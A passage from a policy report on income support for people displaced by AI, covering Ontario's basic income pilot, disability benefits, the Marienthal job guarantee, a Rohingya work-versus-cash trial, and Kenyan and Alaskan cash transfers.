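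Participants were also less satisfied with their income and leisure time than other Germans who would have qualified, so they may have had more to gain from the money. This could make the effect larger than it would be among people who had not applied, but it would not bias the comparison between the two groups.

Gains also lasted for two years in the Georgia trial, so the contrast is not simply between Germany and the United States. *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency* found that 131 people in Stockton, California, who received $500 a month for two years also reported less distress than a comparison group. However, Bohmann and colleagues count Stockton among the trials without lasting gains.

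Savings and individual control seem the most likely reasons for the German result. Displaced workers could have full control of a basic income, but few could save a third of it without wages. Their gains might therefore be smaller or fade sooner, even with a payment of the same size.

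## Canada: basic income for disabled people

OpenResearch excluded people on the main American disability benefits from its trial, whereas in 2017 Ontario began a trial that let people leave its disability programme for a more generous payment with fewer conditions. A new government cancelled the Ontario trial before researchers could measure its effects, but participants' accounts give some idea of what disabled people might gain from a basic income. The trial's rules also show what they could lose if a basic income is badly designed.

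### Ontario's formula

The Ontario Basic Income Pilot ran in three areas: Hamilton and Brantford, Thunder Bay, and the town of Lindsay. The Government of Ontario enrolled more than 4,000 people aged 18 to 64 with incomes under 34,000 Canadian dollars a year, or $48,000 for a couple. It called the payment a basic income, but only people on low incomes could join and the payment shrank as they earned more, so it was really a guaranteed income. A single person's yearly payment was:

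$16,989 − half of earnings + a disability supplement of up to $6,000

Suppose Marc has no disability, while Claire uses a wheelchair and gets the full supplement. Each earns $10,000 a year from a part-time job.

| | Marc | Claire |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Basic payment | $11,989 | $11,989 |
| Disability supplement | $0 | $6,000 |
| Total income before tax | $21,989 | $27,989 |

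Participants had to give up the Ontario Disability Support Program (ODSP), the province's means-tested benefit for disabled people, but kept its drug and dental cover. Most gained a lot of money. With no earnings, Claire would have received about $1,916 a month from the pilot, while ODSP paid a single person at most $1,228 even a few years later. The pilot changed both the amount people received and the conditions attached to it, so nobody can separate their effects.

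The formula would have worked badly for someone who had just lost a job. Mendelson (2021) explains in *Critical lessons from Ontario about how to set up a Basic Income* that officials based payments on the previous year's tax return. If Marc had earned $30,000 one year and then been laid off, the formula would have given him only $1,989 for the next year, or $166 a month. Staff had to improvise ways around the problem. The government also deducted unemployment benefits from the payment dollar for dollar.

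### What people leaving the disability programme said

The most detailed accounts are in *We need to take care of each other*, for which Halpenny interviewed 15 disabled women in April 2019. All but one had been on ODSP.

Many participants were relieved that officials no longer watched them. On ODSP, Martina had been afraid to open brown envelopes in case the programme was reviewing her file, although she had never broken a rule. Shannon said that for the first time in 20 years she did not have to answer to anybody about her spending. Martina was also glad that she did not have to prove she was disabled. But Halpenny notes that the pilot seems, from the little the government published, to have assessed disability much as ODSP did, so new claimants might still have had to pass the medical test.

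The women had different experiences of stigma. Shannon volunteered more because she no longer expected people to ask why she didn't get a job instead. Dorothy found the stigma just as hard on the pilot as on ODSP. Neighbours who had once accused her of faking now complained that she was getting money for nothing. Some of that resentment arose because the trial paid only some people, and a payment to everyone would avoid that.

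Several women said their health improved. Martina has fibromyalgia, which causes chronic pain, and she found that her pain and depression eased when she stopped worrying about money. Melanie, who has schizophrenia, bought better bedding, slept more and had less trouble with hallucinations. But several women temporarily lost their prescription cover when they moved to the pilot.

The effects on work varied. Tanya started a home business, running workshops when she was well and resting when she wasn't. Alexis stopped working to stabilise her mental health. *Southern Ontario's Basic Income Experience* (Ferdosi, McDowell and colleagues, 2020) includes similar accounts from 40 interviews around Hamilton. Many interviewees whose health had kept them on the margins of the job market did not work more, but they generally felt better and found it easier to eat well and pay their debts.

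Ferdosi and colleagues also surveyed 217 recipients, almost 40% of whom had been on ODSP or ordinary welfare. About 79% said their general health had improved. The share was 88% among people who had been working before the pilot and 62% among those who had not. The researchers suggest that the pilot gave people in insecure jobs a steady income as well as extra money, whereas people on ODSP already had a low but steady income.

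Of the 189 people who gave their work status for both periods, 134 had jobs before the pilot and 112 during it, a fall from 71% to 59%. The researchers call this a slight reduction, but it is about three times the fall OpenResearch found in its trial. Of the 32 people who stopped working, 13 went into full-time education. Some of the 32 would probably have left their jobs anyway, but the survey cannot show how many.

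### Why nobody can measure the pilot's effects

The minister responsible, Lisa MacLeod, announced the cancellation on 31 July 2018, less than a year after the first payments. She said extending the scheme to all low-income residents would cost more than $17 billion a year, according to SPON's *‘Humans are suffering’* (2019). The last payments went out in March 2019.

Ontario stopped collecting data when the official evaluators had completed only a baseline survey of about 4,500 recipients and 2,000 people in a comparison group. Without a second survey, they could not compare how the two groups changed. Benns, in *Poverty to hope and back again*, reports that 81% of participants were in moderate or severe psychological distress and 35% were working.

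The pilot's groups may not have been chosen at random. According to Mendelson, the government posted 37,000 invitations in the first few months and enrolled barely 150 people. Social agencies then held meetings where people could apply on the spot, which in his view ended the random selection. But the chair of the pilot's research advisory committee says, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that Hamilton and Thunder Bay did have a randomised trial. Lindsay never had a comparison group.

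The later surveys and interviews relied on volunteers. Ferdosi and colleagues recruited through an anti-poverty group, a basic income network's newsletter and social media, after the government announced it was cancelling the pilot. People who had gained most, or who were angriest about losing the money, had more reason to respond. Suppose 1,000 people received payments and half became healthier. If 170 of those 500 answered the survey, but only 45 of the other 500 did, 79% of respondents would report better health. Respondents also had to recall how they had felt before the pilot, and they knew their answers might help defend it.

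Recipients described the pilot in similar ways across the interview studies. *Insights into the Human Face of the Ontario Basic Income Pilot* (Gokani, Thibault and Fanning, 2025) reports interviews with 20 former recipients in Thunder Bay, who described better health, more secure finances and being treated more like human beings. They also said the cancellation had reversed these gains and reduced their trust in government. Tanya had borrowed money for her business, and after the cancellation was announced she had a panic attack that lasted four days and put her in hospital.

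### Equal payments and unequal costs

Disabled people may need taxis, equipment or a special diet, so a flat payment can leave them with less to live on than others who receive the same amount. Ontario's supplement addressed this problem. If a government paid for a basic income by abolishing disability benefits, some disabled people could end up worse off than before.

The table starts from Halpenny's monthly maximums for a single person in Ontario, which are $733 on ordinary welfare and $1,228 on ODSP. Marc and Claire now have no earnings, and Claire's disability costs her $500 a month, the same as the pilot's full supplement. A flat payment of $1,000 replaces both programmes.

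| Per month | Marc | Claire |
|---|---|---|
| Existing benefit | $733 | $1,228 |
| Left after disability costs | $733 | $728 |
| Flat payment | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Left after disability costs | $1,000 | $500 |

The existing benefits leave Marc and Claire with almost the same amount for ordinary living costs. The flat payment makes Marc $267 better off and Claire $228 worse off, leaving her with half as much to live on as he has.

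The pilot's basic rate, without the supplement, was about $1,416 a month, or $188 more than ODSP. Claire would still be worse off on that rate if she lost her drug and dental cover and had to spend more than $188 a month to replace it. Participants in the pilot kept this cover, but they sometimes paid for other things that ODSP might have provided. Alexis used her basic income to buy batteries and devices that the province had previously paid for, though she was happy to do so instead of arguing with a caseworker.

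A government can make the basic payment unconditional, but to pay a supplement for the extra costs of disability, it has to assess who qualifies and how much they need. The assessment would matter less, though, because if Claire failed it, she would lose only the supplement. She would keep the basic payment and would not have to look for work.

### British Columbia's case for a targeted payment

In 2018 the government of British Columbia asked three economists whether the province should adopt a basic income. In *Covering All the Basics*, Green, Kesselman and Tedds (2021) advised against a basic income for everyone. They recommended improving existing programmes and paying disabled people a targeted basic income without work conditions. Young people leaving the care system would also get one, according to UBC's *B.C. has better tools than universal basic income*.

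Their first objection was cost. The report, as quoted by BIV (2021), calls basic income "a very costly approach to addressing any specific goal, such as poverty reduction". Suppose 100 of a town's 1,000 adults are each $5,000 a year below the poverty line. Paying only those 100 what they lack costs $500,000. Paying $5,000 to all 1,000 adults costs $5 million, or $50,000 for each person lifted out of poverty. The economists simulated 1,640 designs. According to a summary of *Covering All the Basics*, a universal payment reduced poverty sharply but cost far more per poor person helped than targeted payments did.

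The high cost also makes it harder to pay enough. A worker on low wages may need only a top-up, while a disabled person with no earnings needs a full income and may have extra costs. A payment small enough to give to everyone could easily be too small for someone with no other income. The economists also argued that people's needs are too complex and varied for cash payments to meet. A disabled person may need home care or an accessible flat, and money is little help if none are available.

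The burden of a basic income would be less than $5 million, because taxes could take the money back from people who don't need it. But the necessary tax rates would also reduce how much of their earnings people keep.

They can also point to benefits that a count of poor people leaves out. In the 1970s an experiment in Manitoba offered a guaranteed income to everyone in one community. According to Mendelson, Evelyn Forget later found that hospital admissions fell significantly, particularly for mental health problems and injuries, and that more teenagers stayed on for the final year of school. Forget also co-wrote a critical study of the panel's report, Smith-Carrier, Forget and colleagues (2024), in *‘Covering all the [welfare] basics’*.

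The Ontario Disability Support Program (ODSP) provides a stronger objection to a basic income limited to disabled people, because it already targets them. In 2018–19 it rejected just over 40% of new applicants at an early stage as not disabled enough, yet nearly 60% of appeals to the tribunal that year succeeded. It refused Louise, who had fibromyalgia and cancer, for seven years. A targeted basic income would remove work conditions, but it would still exclude people like Louise if officials applied the same test. It would also exclude healthy workers displaced by AI.

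Both sides want disabled people to have an adequate income without work conditions, and they disagree more about everyone else. The panel's approach could pay disabled people more for the same public spending, but it depends on a fair test of disability, which Ontario did not have.

### The Canada Disability Benefit

Since July 2025 the federal government has paid its own benefit, the Canada Disability Benefit. It goes to people aged 18 to 64 who have a low income and an approved certificate for the disability tax credit, according to AbleCanada's *The Canada Disability Benefit* (2026). None of these conditions requires people to look for work.

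The benefit began at up to $200 a month, less than half of Ontario's supplement. Maytree, an anti-poverty foundation, put the total income of a single disabled person on ODSP at $17,039 in 2023. The full benefit would add $2,400 a year, bringing that to $19,439. This is $3,550 less than the most the pilot paid such a person in 2018, even before adjusting for inflation. In an exchange published by the Senate of Canada, a senator said some advocates doubted that the benefit would reduce poverty at all. Recipients could gain less than the full amount if their province cut its own payments in response.

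Applicants also object to the cost of the certificate. Even people whom Ontario already accepts as disabled need one, and they may have to pay for the medical paperwork. In Moffitt's model of who claims, this raises the cost of claiming a fairly small benefit. The government has accepted part of this criticism, and since September 2026 it has been able to pay recipients $150 for each certificate that entitles them to the benefit, according to the Government of Canada's *About the Canada Disability Benefit program*. But the money comes only after a successful claim, so it doesn't help people who can't afford the paperwork upfront or whose application fails. Recipients and their partners must also file tax returns every year, or the payments stop.

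It is unclear how many people have received the benefit. The government expects it to help more than 600,000, but its representative did not have the latest number when the senator asked. The Parliamentary Budget Officer's *Canada Disability Benefit Supplemental Payment for Disability Tax Credit Certifications* (2025) projected that the $150 payments would cost $97 million in 2026–27, which implies about 647,000 payments. The government backdates the benefit by up to two years. According to Narcity's *You could get $200 from this new government benefit in December*, people who have been eligible from the start therefore have until June 2027 to apply without losing any money.

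## Work or cash: the Marienthal job guarantee and a refugee-camp trial

A job often provides routine, colleagues and respect as well as wages, and a monthly payment can directly replace only the wages. If displaced workers miss the other things as much as the money, even a generous basic income would leave much of the harm in place. Researchers in Austria and Bangladesh have studied the effects of offering unemployed people work instead.

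### What a job gives besides pay

During the Great Depression, the factory that dominated the Austrian town of Marienthal closed, and most residents lost their jobs. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the town in the early 1930s and sorted its unemployed people into four types: unbroken, resigned, desperate and apathetic.

Jahoda later argued that a job has five latent benefits, meaning benefits that aren't the reason people take it: time structure, social contact, status, regular activity and a purpose shared with others. She thought unemployed people were distressed mainly because they had lost these. The psychologist David Fryer replied that they were distressed mainly because they had lost income, since people who are short of money cannot plan ahead and so lose control over their lives.

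An adequate and secure payment should prevent most of the distress if Fryer is right, but a lot of it would remain if Jahoda is right. The original study could not settle the question because the people of Marienthal had lost their wages and their work at the same time.

*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by four Google DeepMind researchers, reports that later research gives some support to both. In an Australian study of unemployed people, financial strain was the strongest predictor of low wellbeing. Status, time structure and shared purpose also predicted wellbeing, but social contact and regular activity did not.

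Studies of factory closures are similarly mixed. Danish workers who lost their jobs this way had a 79% higher death rate that year and an 11% higher one 20 years later. Denmark has a strong welfare system, so money may not be the whole explanation. But in the United States, more generous unemployment benefits reduced the effect of unemployment on suicide risk, as Fryer would expect.

### Offering everyone a job in Marienthal

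In October 2020 the public employment service of Lower Austria started a job guarantee, a public offer of a paid job to everyone in a defined group who wants one. It covered all residents of Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal, who had been unemployed for at least nine months. The programme ran until March 2024. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) evaluates it.

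Participants began with about eight weeks of training. They could lose their unemployment benefit for skipping the training, but not for refusing the job that followed. Nobody refused. The jobs paid the collectively agreed minimum wage, around €1,500 a month in 2020. Of the 112 people who qualified over the life of the programme, 80 found work. A new social enterprise employed 45 of them, mostly in trades such as carpentry, tailoring and gardening. The other 35 went to ordinary employers, most of whom received a subsidy.

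One participant, Werner, was 60 and had sent more than 600 job applications in three years. He went to work documenting Marienthal's history for the local museum.

About 30% of the first 62 participants had a recorded disability or medical condition. The programme adapted jobs for them by shortening hours or limiting tasks, and gave them access to occupational physicians and social workers. Unlike applicants for disability benefits, they did not have to prove that they were unable to work. In a parallel interview study by the sociologists Quinz and Flecker, participants with health problems or broken work histories had often given up hope of a stable job and were grateful for the offer. But the programme was open only to people registered as unemployed, so it provides no evidence about people already receiving a disability pension.

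### What changed for participants

Kasy and Lehner sorted the first 62 participants into pairs with similar ages, education, health and work histories. They randomly chose one person from each pair to start four months before the other. In February 2021, the early starters were due to have been in their jobs for about two months, while the late starters had just begun training.

The researchers also surveyed long-term unemployed people in three similar towns without a job guarantee, so that they could make a comparison a year later, when both groups of participants had started. The table gives differences on scales from 0 to 1, where a positive figure is an improvement.

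| Measure | Early starters compared with late starters, 2021 | All participants compared with other towns, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined benefits of work | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| Social status | −0.01 (not significant) | +0.13 |
| Physical health | +0.07 (not significant) | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Symptoms of depression | +0.05 (not significant) | +0.04 (not significant) |

The combined measure includes money, so it supports Jahoda less than it seems to. It averages her five latent benefits with a sixth item, financial strain, which improved the most, by 0.20, and accounts for almost a third of the total gain. Social recognition rose by 0.14 and activity by 0.11. Time structure rose by only 0.05, and that change could be due to chance, as could the changes in social contact and shared purpose.

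Kasy and Lehner describe the gains in these latent benefits as large, but only about 20 people in each group answered the questions. The researchers also tested only for improvements. Under the more usual test, which also allows for harm, financial strain is the only part of the measure that clearly shows a statistically significant improvement.

Even before they started a job, late starters rated their social status higher than people in the other towns did. Kasy and Lehner suggest that people felt better once they knew a job was coming, which would explain why early starters had no advantage over late starters. The towns may also have differed in other ways, and only about a third of the people contacted in the other towns responded, compared with about three-quarters in Gramatneusiedl.

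### Jobs, displacement and cost

Over three and a half years, participants spent an average of 771 days in work, compared with 216 days for similar people in the other towns. More than 90% of the extra days were in subsidised jobs, so the programme did little to move people into ordinary work.

Kasy and Lehner found no sign that the job guarantee led people to stop looking for work while they waited to qualify. People unemployed for less than nine months found jobs faster in Gramatneusiedl than in a weighted average of similar towns.

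The guaranteed jobs did not seem to replace ordinary ones either. Long-term unemployment fell by about 1.5 percentage points, to less than 1% of the working-age population, with no clear rise in short-term unemployment. Total unemployment also fell, but roughly three in ten comparison towns did at least as well without a job guarantee, so the guaranteed jobs may still have replaced some ordinary ones.

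The programme's cost depends on what the calculation includes. Kasy and Lehner put public spending at €1,092 a month for each eligible person, compared with €850 in the other towns, where most of the money went on unemployment benefits. In a 2026 brief for Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, they put the net cost at about €220 a month per participant, after taxes and the social enterprise's sales, and the net income gain at €153. Giving each participant the €220 in cash would have raised their income by about €67 more, so the guarantee was better value only if the other benefits of having a job were worth more than that to each person.

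The trial cannot show whether the job or the extra money caused the effects, because participants got both at once. Early starters received about €1,280 a month on average, 44% more than the late starters. Kasy and Lehner consider the extra income unlikely to explain such large effects, and point to cash trials that found little improvement in wellbeing. But in the German trial, cash clearly improved wellbeing. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to pay people with and without jobs the same amount.

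### Equal money, with and without work

Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, did this with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh who had fled mass violence in Myanmar and could not legally take formal jobs. 11% had worked in the previous month, and 78% met the threshold for depression on a standard questionnaire.

The researchers randomly assigned small areas of the camps to one of three groups for eight weeks. In the work group, people walked around their area four times a day and recorded what 15 neighbours were doing. This took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week, and paid an average of 450 taka ($5.30) a week. The cash group received the same 450 taka for answering a five-minute weekly survey, and the comparison group received 50 taka for the survey. The researchers estimated that 450 taka was enough to at least double what a refugee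 could normally consume.

Work raised a combined index of wellbeing by 0.21, while cash raised it by 0.06, which could be due to chance. The work group's depression scores improved by 0.24 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for a year-long counselling programme in the same camps. Workers also scored higher on tests of memory and arithmetic, which they could not have done just by telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. Satisfaction with life rose in both groups, so cash did have some value.

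At the end, the researchers offered the workers a surprise extra week of work and asked what wage they would accept. About 70% were willing to do it for nothing (the paper's abstract gives 66%). About 55% chose the unpaid week even when they could instead earn 200 taka, roughly the average refugee's savings, by answering a short survey. Their choices had real consequences, and nearly everyone who wanted the extra week completed it. Hope of a future job probably doesn't explain this, because six weeks later former workers were no more likely than the cash group to expect work.

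### Why the refugees valued the job

The results fit only part of Jahoda's list. Some workers received a calendar of their working days in advance, but the extra structure made no difference to their wellbeing. Workers had only slightly more conversations than the cash group, and people who had been idle for more of the day did not benefit more from the job.

The clearest change was in how valuable people felt to their families. Compared with cash, work raised this by 0.17 standard deviations, almost entirely because of men. Men in the work group ranked themselves higher within their families, while men who received only cash ranked themselves lower. According to IPA's *The Psychosocial Value of Employment in Refugee Camps*, employed men were 30% less likely to be moderately or severely depressed. Women also benefited from the job, but they gained nearly as much from cash alone. Men are the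 traditional breadwinners in this community, so a payment without work may have made some of them feel like a burden.

Workers' wellbeing fell by about 0.1 standard deviations for each day since they had last worked, so being employed in name only was probably not enough to sustain it. This is a reason not to create jobs with nothing to do.

A guaranteed job elsewhere might be less pleasant. In the World Bank's *Valuing work and the nonmonetary, psychosocial value of employment*, the economist Kathleen Beegle points out that public works in poor countries usually involve heavier labour, such as repairing roads, further from home. The trial also lasted only eight weeks, and its participants had lost their homes and had few other ways to be useful. Hussam and colleagues warn against applying the size of the effect to other places. Still, their trial is the most direct evidence that work can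 improve wellbeing more than its pay alone would.

### Why unemployed people feel better when they retire

If status matters this much, being called retired instead of unemployed might help even when nothing else changes. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, found such a case in a survey that followed the same Germans for years. People who retired from a job were about as satisfied with life as before. People who retired from unemployment became more satisfied, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. Their satisfaction rose by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, according to Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014). The researchers write in a VoxEU article that this returned them to their level of satisfaction before their last spell of unemployment.

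Hetschko and colleagues attribute the improvement to a social norm that healthy adults of working age should have a job. The norm does not apply to pensioners, so retirement ends the sense of falling short. In an earlier presentation of the work, they report that the gain was larger for men, who may feel more pressure to work. It was also larger when an outside event determined the timing of retirement, so the gain does not seem to come from people retiring when their lives were already improving.

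Retirees also no longer have to apply for jobs and be turned down, and their pensions do not stop if they miss an appointment. This relief could raise their satisfaction without any change in status. The Dutch trials provide some evidence against this explanation, because freeing people from the duty to look for work did not reliably improve their wellbeing, but the trials were small.

If the norm is the main cause, a 40-year-old on a basic income could be free of every official requirement and still feel that she ought to have a job. The people around her would also matter. Chan and colleagues cite a British study in which unemployment did less harm to people if their partner was also out of work, or if other people of the same sex in their region were.

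### What retirees and lottery winners add

Chan and colleagues compare several groups who live without a job or could afford to, and identify three factors that affect how they fare. The first is choice, which covers whether people stopped working voluntarily and how much control they keep afterwards. The second is whether they have substitutes for what a job provides. The third is social context, including norms about work and the strength of the safety net.

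Retirees tend to fare better when they chose to stop working. More than 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives, and in one study about 70% of people went through retirement with little change in wellbeing. But the 20% to 30% of retirees who feel they were forced out, for example by illness or a layoff, report worse physical and mental health than voluntary retirees, even after researchers adjust for differences in health and income. In one study, mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job fared worse than mothers who worked from necessity and would rather have been at home. Workers displaced by AI would mostly resemble the people who were out of work against their wishes.

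The review uses lottery winners to show that people value work for more than money. In American and Swedish studies, 85% to 89% of winners kept working, although average prizes ranged from just under $400,000 to $7.2 million. Many used the money to take unpaid leave or work shorter hours.

This is good evidence that many people like their jobs, but weaker evidence that people would miss any job, since winners in rewarding work were more likely to stay. A $400,000 prize may also be too small to retire on, particularly for someone young.

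Chan and colleagues conclude that purely material support such as basic income is "valuable but highly insufficient". They argue that it does not replace the latent benefits of work or change the norm that people should have a job. Such support could also leave people dependent on whoever pays. In the Gulf states, for example, governments had long supported citizens with public jobs and subsidies. When they cut subsidies after oil prices fell, they often met protests with repression.

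The review leaves out the basic income trials, so this conclusion rests on comparisons with other groups. The German trial partly conflicts with it, because recipients reported a greater sense of purpose from cash alone, though nearly all of them also had jobs. The refugee-camp trial supports it more directly. Cash alone seems insufficient for many people who want a job and cannot get one, but the case for this is much weaker for people who would be glad to stop working.

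### Whether volunteering could replace a job

One objection is that people can find routine, company and purpose without an employer. Someone with a secure income could coach a football team or help at a food bank. Older people who volunteer tend to be healthier and more satisfied with their lives. Chan and colleagues report benefits from as little as one hour a week, with little further gain beyond two. Hobbies and occasional childcare for grandchildren are also linked to better mental health, although being a grandchild's main carer often has the opposite effect.

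Most of this evidence concerns people past working age, who are no longer expected to have a job. A 35-year-old volunteer could be busy all week and still dread being asked what she does for a living. Healthy and contented people may also be more likely to volunteer in the first place.

Many people may not take up such activities without an invitation. When Americans in the OpenResearch trial worked less, leisure increased more than any other use of their time, and there was no consistent rise in unpaid activities such as volunteering in the German and Dutch trials. If a government wanted volunteering to replace some of what a job provides, it would probably have to pay for organisers and offer people specific roles, as the Austrian programme offered them specific jobs.

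The best sign that this could work is that most of the refugees were willing to do the same task unpaid for an extra week, which is close to volunteering. But they had already spent eight weeks as paid employees, and their families had seen them earn. Researchers could test whether the wage itself gives work its status by paying two groups the same amount, one as wages and the other as an unconditional payment alongside organised volunteering.

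## Whether the findings would hold if jobs became scarce

Mass displacement by AI would make jobs far scarcer than they were in almost all the cases so far. It could also change how long people need support, how many receive it and who pays for it. The table compares ten cases, with effects on employment in percentage points unless otherwise noted.

| Case | Who received it | Payment | Main conditions | Effect on work | Effect on wellbeing |
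|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US disability insurance | People who pass a medical test | About $1,630 a month, often until retirement | Proof of ill health, earnings limit | −28 among marginal applicants | Fewer bankruptcies and foreclosures |
| British disability benefit | New claimants who had to prepare for work | £29.05 a week less from 2017 | Work preparation, backed by sanctions | No clear change after the cut | More poverty, poorer mental health |
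| Virginia food aid | Adults under 50 without children | About $189 a month for groceries | 80 hours a month of work or similar | No detectable rise | Not measured |
| Finland | People on the minimum unemployment benefit | €560 a month for two years | None for most people | Little or no rise | Higher, but few answered the survey |
| Utrecht | Volunteers on social assistance | The ordinary benefit | No duty to look for work | No clear change at first, more work later | No reliable change |
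| OpenResearch | Adults aged 21 to 40 on low incomes | $1,000 a month for three years | None | −4.1 | Better for about a year |
| Germany | People living alone, nearly all with jobs | €1,200 a month for three years | None | −0.3 (range −5 to +5) | Better, even 18 months afterwards |
| Ontario | Adults on low incomes | Up to 1,416 Canadian dollars a month, plus 500 for disability | Low income; payment shrank with earnings | Unknown | Unknown, though many reported better health |
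| Marienthal | People unemployed for at least nine months | About €1,500 a month in wages | Training, then a job | +555 days, mostly in subsidised jobs | Less financial strain, more recognition |
| Refugee camps | Refugees barred from formal jobs | About $5.30 a week for eight weeks | Part-time work for one group, none for another | Not measured | Better with work, little change with cash |

Employment barely changed in the short run when Virginia imposed a work requirement or when Finland and Utrecht lifted one. Payments that people could keep while working reduced employment far less than disability insurance did. Poor health explains part of that gap, and so do disability insurance's earnings limit and long wait for a decision.

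The longest-lasting improvements in wellbeing were in Germany, where recipients had jobs and saved much of the money. Wellbeing hardly changed among refugees who received cash and had nothing to do. But the cases differ in so many ways that these patterns are only suggestive.

### Ten applicants for every vacancy

Vivalt and colleagues note that wages for low-paid workers were rising rapidly during the OpenResearch trial, so employers may have struggled to replace recipients who stopped working. If there were ten applicants for every vacancy, an employer could usually replace someone who left, and total employment would hardly change. A trial would still show a fall in employment, because it compares recipients with non-recipients and does not count the people who take the vacated jobs. People would also hesitate to leave a job they might never get back. For both reasons, the trials probably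 overstate how much a payment would reduce employment when jobs are scarce.

A work-search requirement would achieve little if jobs were scarce. If 100 people compete for 10 vacancies and each sends 5 applications a month, each employer receives 50. If officials require 20 applications from each person, each employer receives 200 and still hires one person.

Suppose officials impose the requirement on only 50 of the 100 people, and those 50 get 8 of the 10 jobs. Then 16% of them have found work, compared with 4% of the others. A study comparing the two groups would make the requirement look very effective, although it had not increased the number of people in work.

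Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, tested for this problem in France. They randomly varied the share of young graduates looking for work who were offered intensive job counselling in each of 235 areas, from none to all. According to a briefing from J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, people with the offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a lasting job after eight months than other jobseekers in the same area. But those other jobseekers were 2.1 points less likely to have one than people in areas without the programme, so most of the apparent gain came at their expense.

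Where competition for jobs was strongest, jobseekers who were not offered counselling were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a lasting job. After a year, even those who were offered it were no better off. Counselling offers help and a work-search requirement relies on a threat, but both are meant to make some people compete harder for the same vacancies.

The Swiss evidence from Bern suggests that searching more helps when vacancies are plentiful. Michaillat (2012), in *Do Matching Frictions Explain Unemployment?*, separates unemployment caused by a shortage of jobs from unemployment caused by the time workers and employers take to find each other. In the paper's model of the US economy, there is no shortage when unemployment is below 4.8%, as it is now. When unemployment reaches 8%, the shortage accounts for more than 6 of the 8 percentage points. Landais, Michaillat and Saez conclude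 that unemployment benefits should be more generous in recessions, when one person's extra searching mostly reduces someone else's chances. Their argument concerns temporary slumps, but it would apply for longer if AI made the shortage permanent.

### The falling cost of working less

When people work less, the economy loses what they would have produced. If a payment led 100 people to each work 100 fewer hours a year, or about two hours a week, the lost work would be worth $170,000 at $17 an hour, the average pay in the OpenResearch trial. If AI can do the same tasks for $4 an hour, employers have little reason to pay a person more than that, and the loss falls to $40,000. Low wages might lead people to cut their hours further, but even if they cut them by four times as much, the loss would be $160,000.

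This reasoning holds only for work that AI can largely take over. In the model from *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI always raises output per worker but lowers wages only if it is a close substitute for labour. If AI instead makes workers more productive, their wages rise, although a larger share of total income goes to the owners of capital. If AI tools raised the value of a nurse's hour from $40 to $60, each hour she stopped working because of a payment would cost the economy $60 instead of $40.

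### A payment with no end date

Short trials could understate how much lifelong payments would reduce work, because more people might give up a career for a payment that lasted for life than for one that lasted three years. Disability insurance provides some reassurance because it often lasts until retirement, yet each extra dollar lowered recipients' earnings only slightly more than in the OpenResearch trial. However, the two groups differ in health and age.

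*Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reports on a trial in Kenya that directly tests the effect of duration. The researchers randomly assigned 295 villages to four groups, and the charity GiveDirectly made the payments.

| Villages | Payment to each adult |
|---|---|
| 44 | $0.75 a day for 12 years |
| 80 | $0.75 a day for two years |
| 71 | About $500, in two instalments |
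| 100 | Nothing |

The researchers surveyed households just before the two-year payments ended. By then, adults in all the paid villages had received about the same amount, but only those in the 12-year group expected much more to come. That group should have worked less if the prospect of long-term support discouraged work, but total working hours did not fall in any group.

People changed the kind of work they did instead. In the 12-year villages, they spent fewer hours on other people's farms and more on their own businesses. The number of non-farm businesses rose by 25%, and their income after costs, not counting the owners' own labour, nearly doubled. Depression fell in all the paid villages, and by about twice as much in the 12-year group as in the group that received $500 at once. The researchers were puzzled that people in the 12-year group felt less in control of their lives, the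 opposite of the German result.

These results are a better guide to the effect of an end date than to how much people in rich countries would work. Many of the villagers probably lacked the money to start a business, so the cash opened up work they couldn't otherwise have done. Knight (2026), in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*, reports that a meta-analysis of 72 cash programmes in low- and middle-income countries found that payments increased work on average. The larger trials in the United States found a decrease. The Kenyan survey also took place less than two years into a 12-year programme, and people's plans may change as the payments continue.

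### A payment to everyone

Since 1982 Alaska has paid almost every resident, including children, a yearly dividend from its oil fund. The dividend is the best evidence on a permanent payment to a whole population in a rich country. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compares Alaska with a weighted mix of other states, including Utah, Wyoming and Washington, where employment had been similar before the dividend. Between 1982 and 2014, employment was 0.1 percentage points higher in Alaska than in the mix, with a plausible range from 3.0 points lower to 3.3 points higher. The share of people working part time was 1.8 points higher, apparently because more married women did so.

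Studies of lottery winners suggest that the extra income alone should have lowered employment by about 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think local spending made up for much of this. They assume that people spent half of the average dividend of $1,495, and that 69% of that spending, or about $516 per person, stayed in the state. Earlier research suggests that $100,000 of spending creates about 1.9 jobs, so the dividend would create about one job for every 100 residents. That would raise employment by about 1 point, leaving an expected fall of 0.7 points.

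Alaska's experience makes a large fall in employment unlikely, but it can't rule out a modest one because the dividend is small. If Alaskans responded to each dollar as OpenResearch's participants did, a $1,495 dividend would lower employment by about half a percentage point, far too little for this method to detect.

Spending had a larger effect in rural Kenya. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) studied one-off payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households in an experiment covering 653 villages. Each dollar added about $2.50 to the local economy, and prices hardly rose. Households that received nothing also benefited.

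Trials that pay a few people scattered across a city don't measure how recipients' spending supports jobs, so they probably overstate how much a payment to everyone would reduce employment. But AI could weaken the link between spending and jobs. Spending $50 of a basic income on a haircut helps keep a barber in work, while spending it on an AI tutor may support hardly any work.

### Taxes to pay for it

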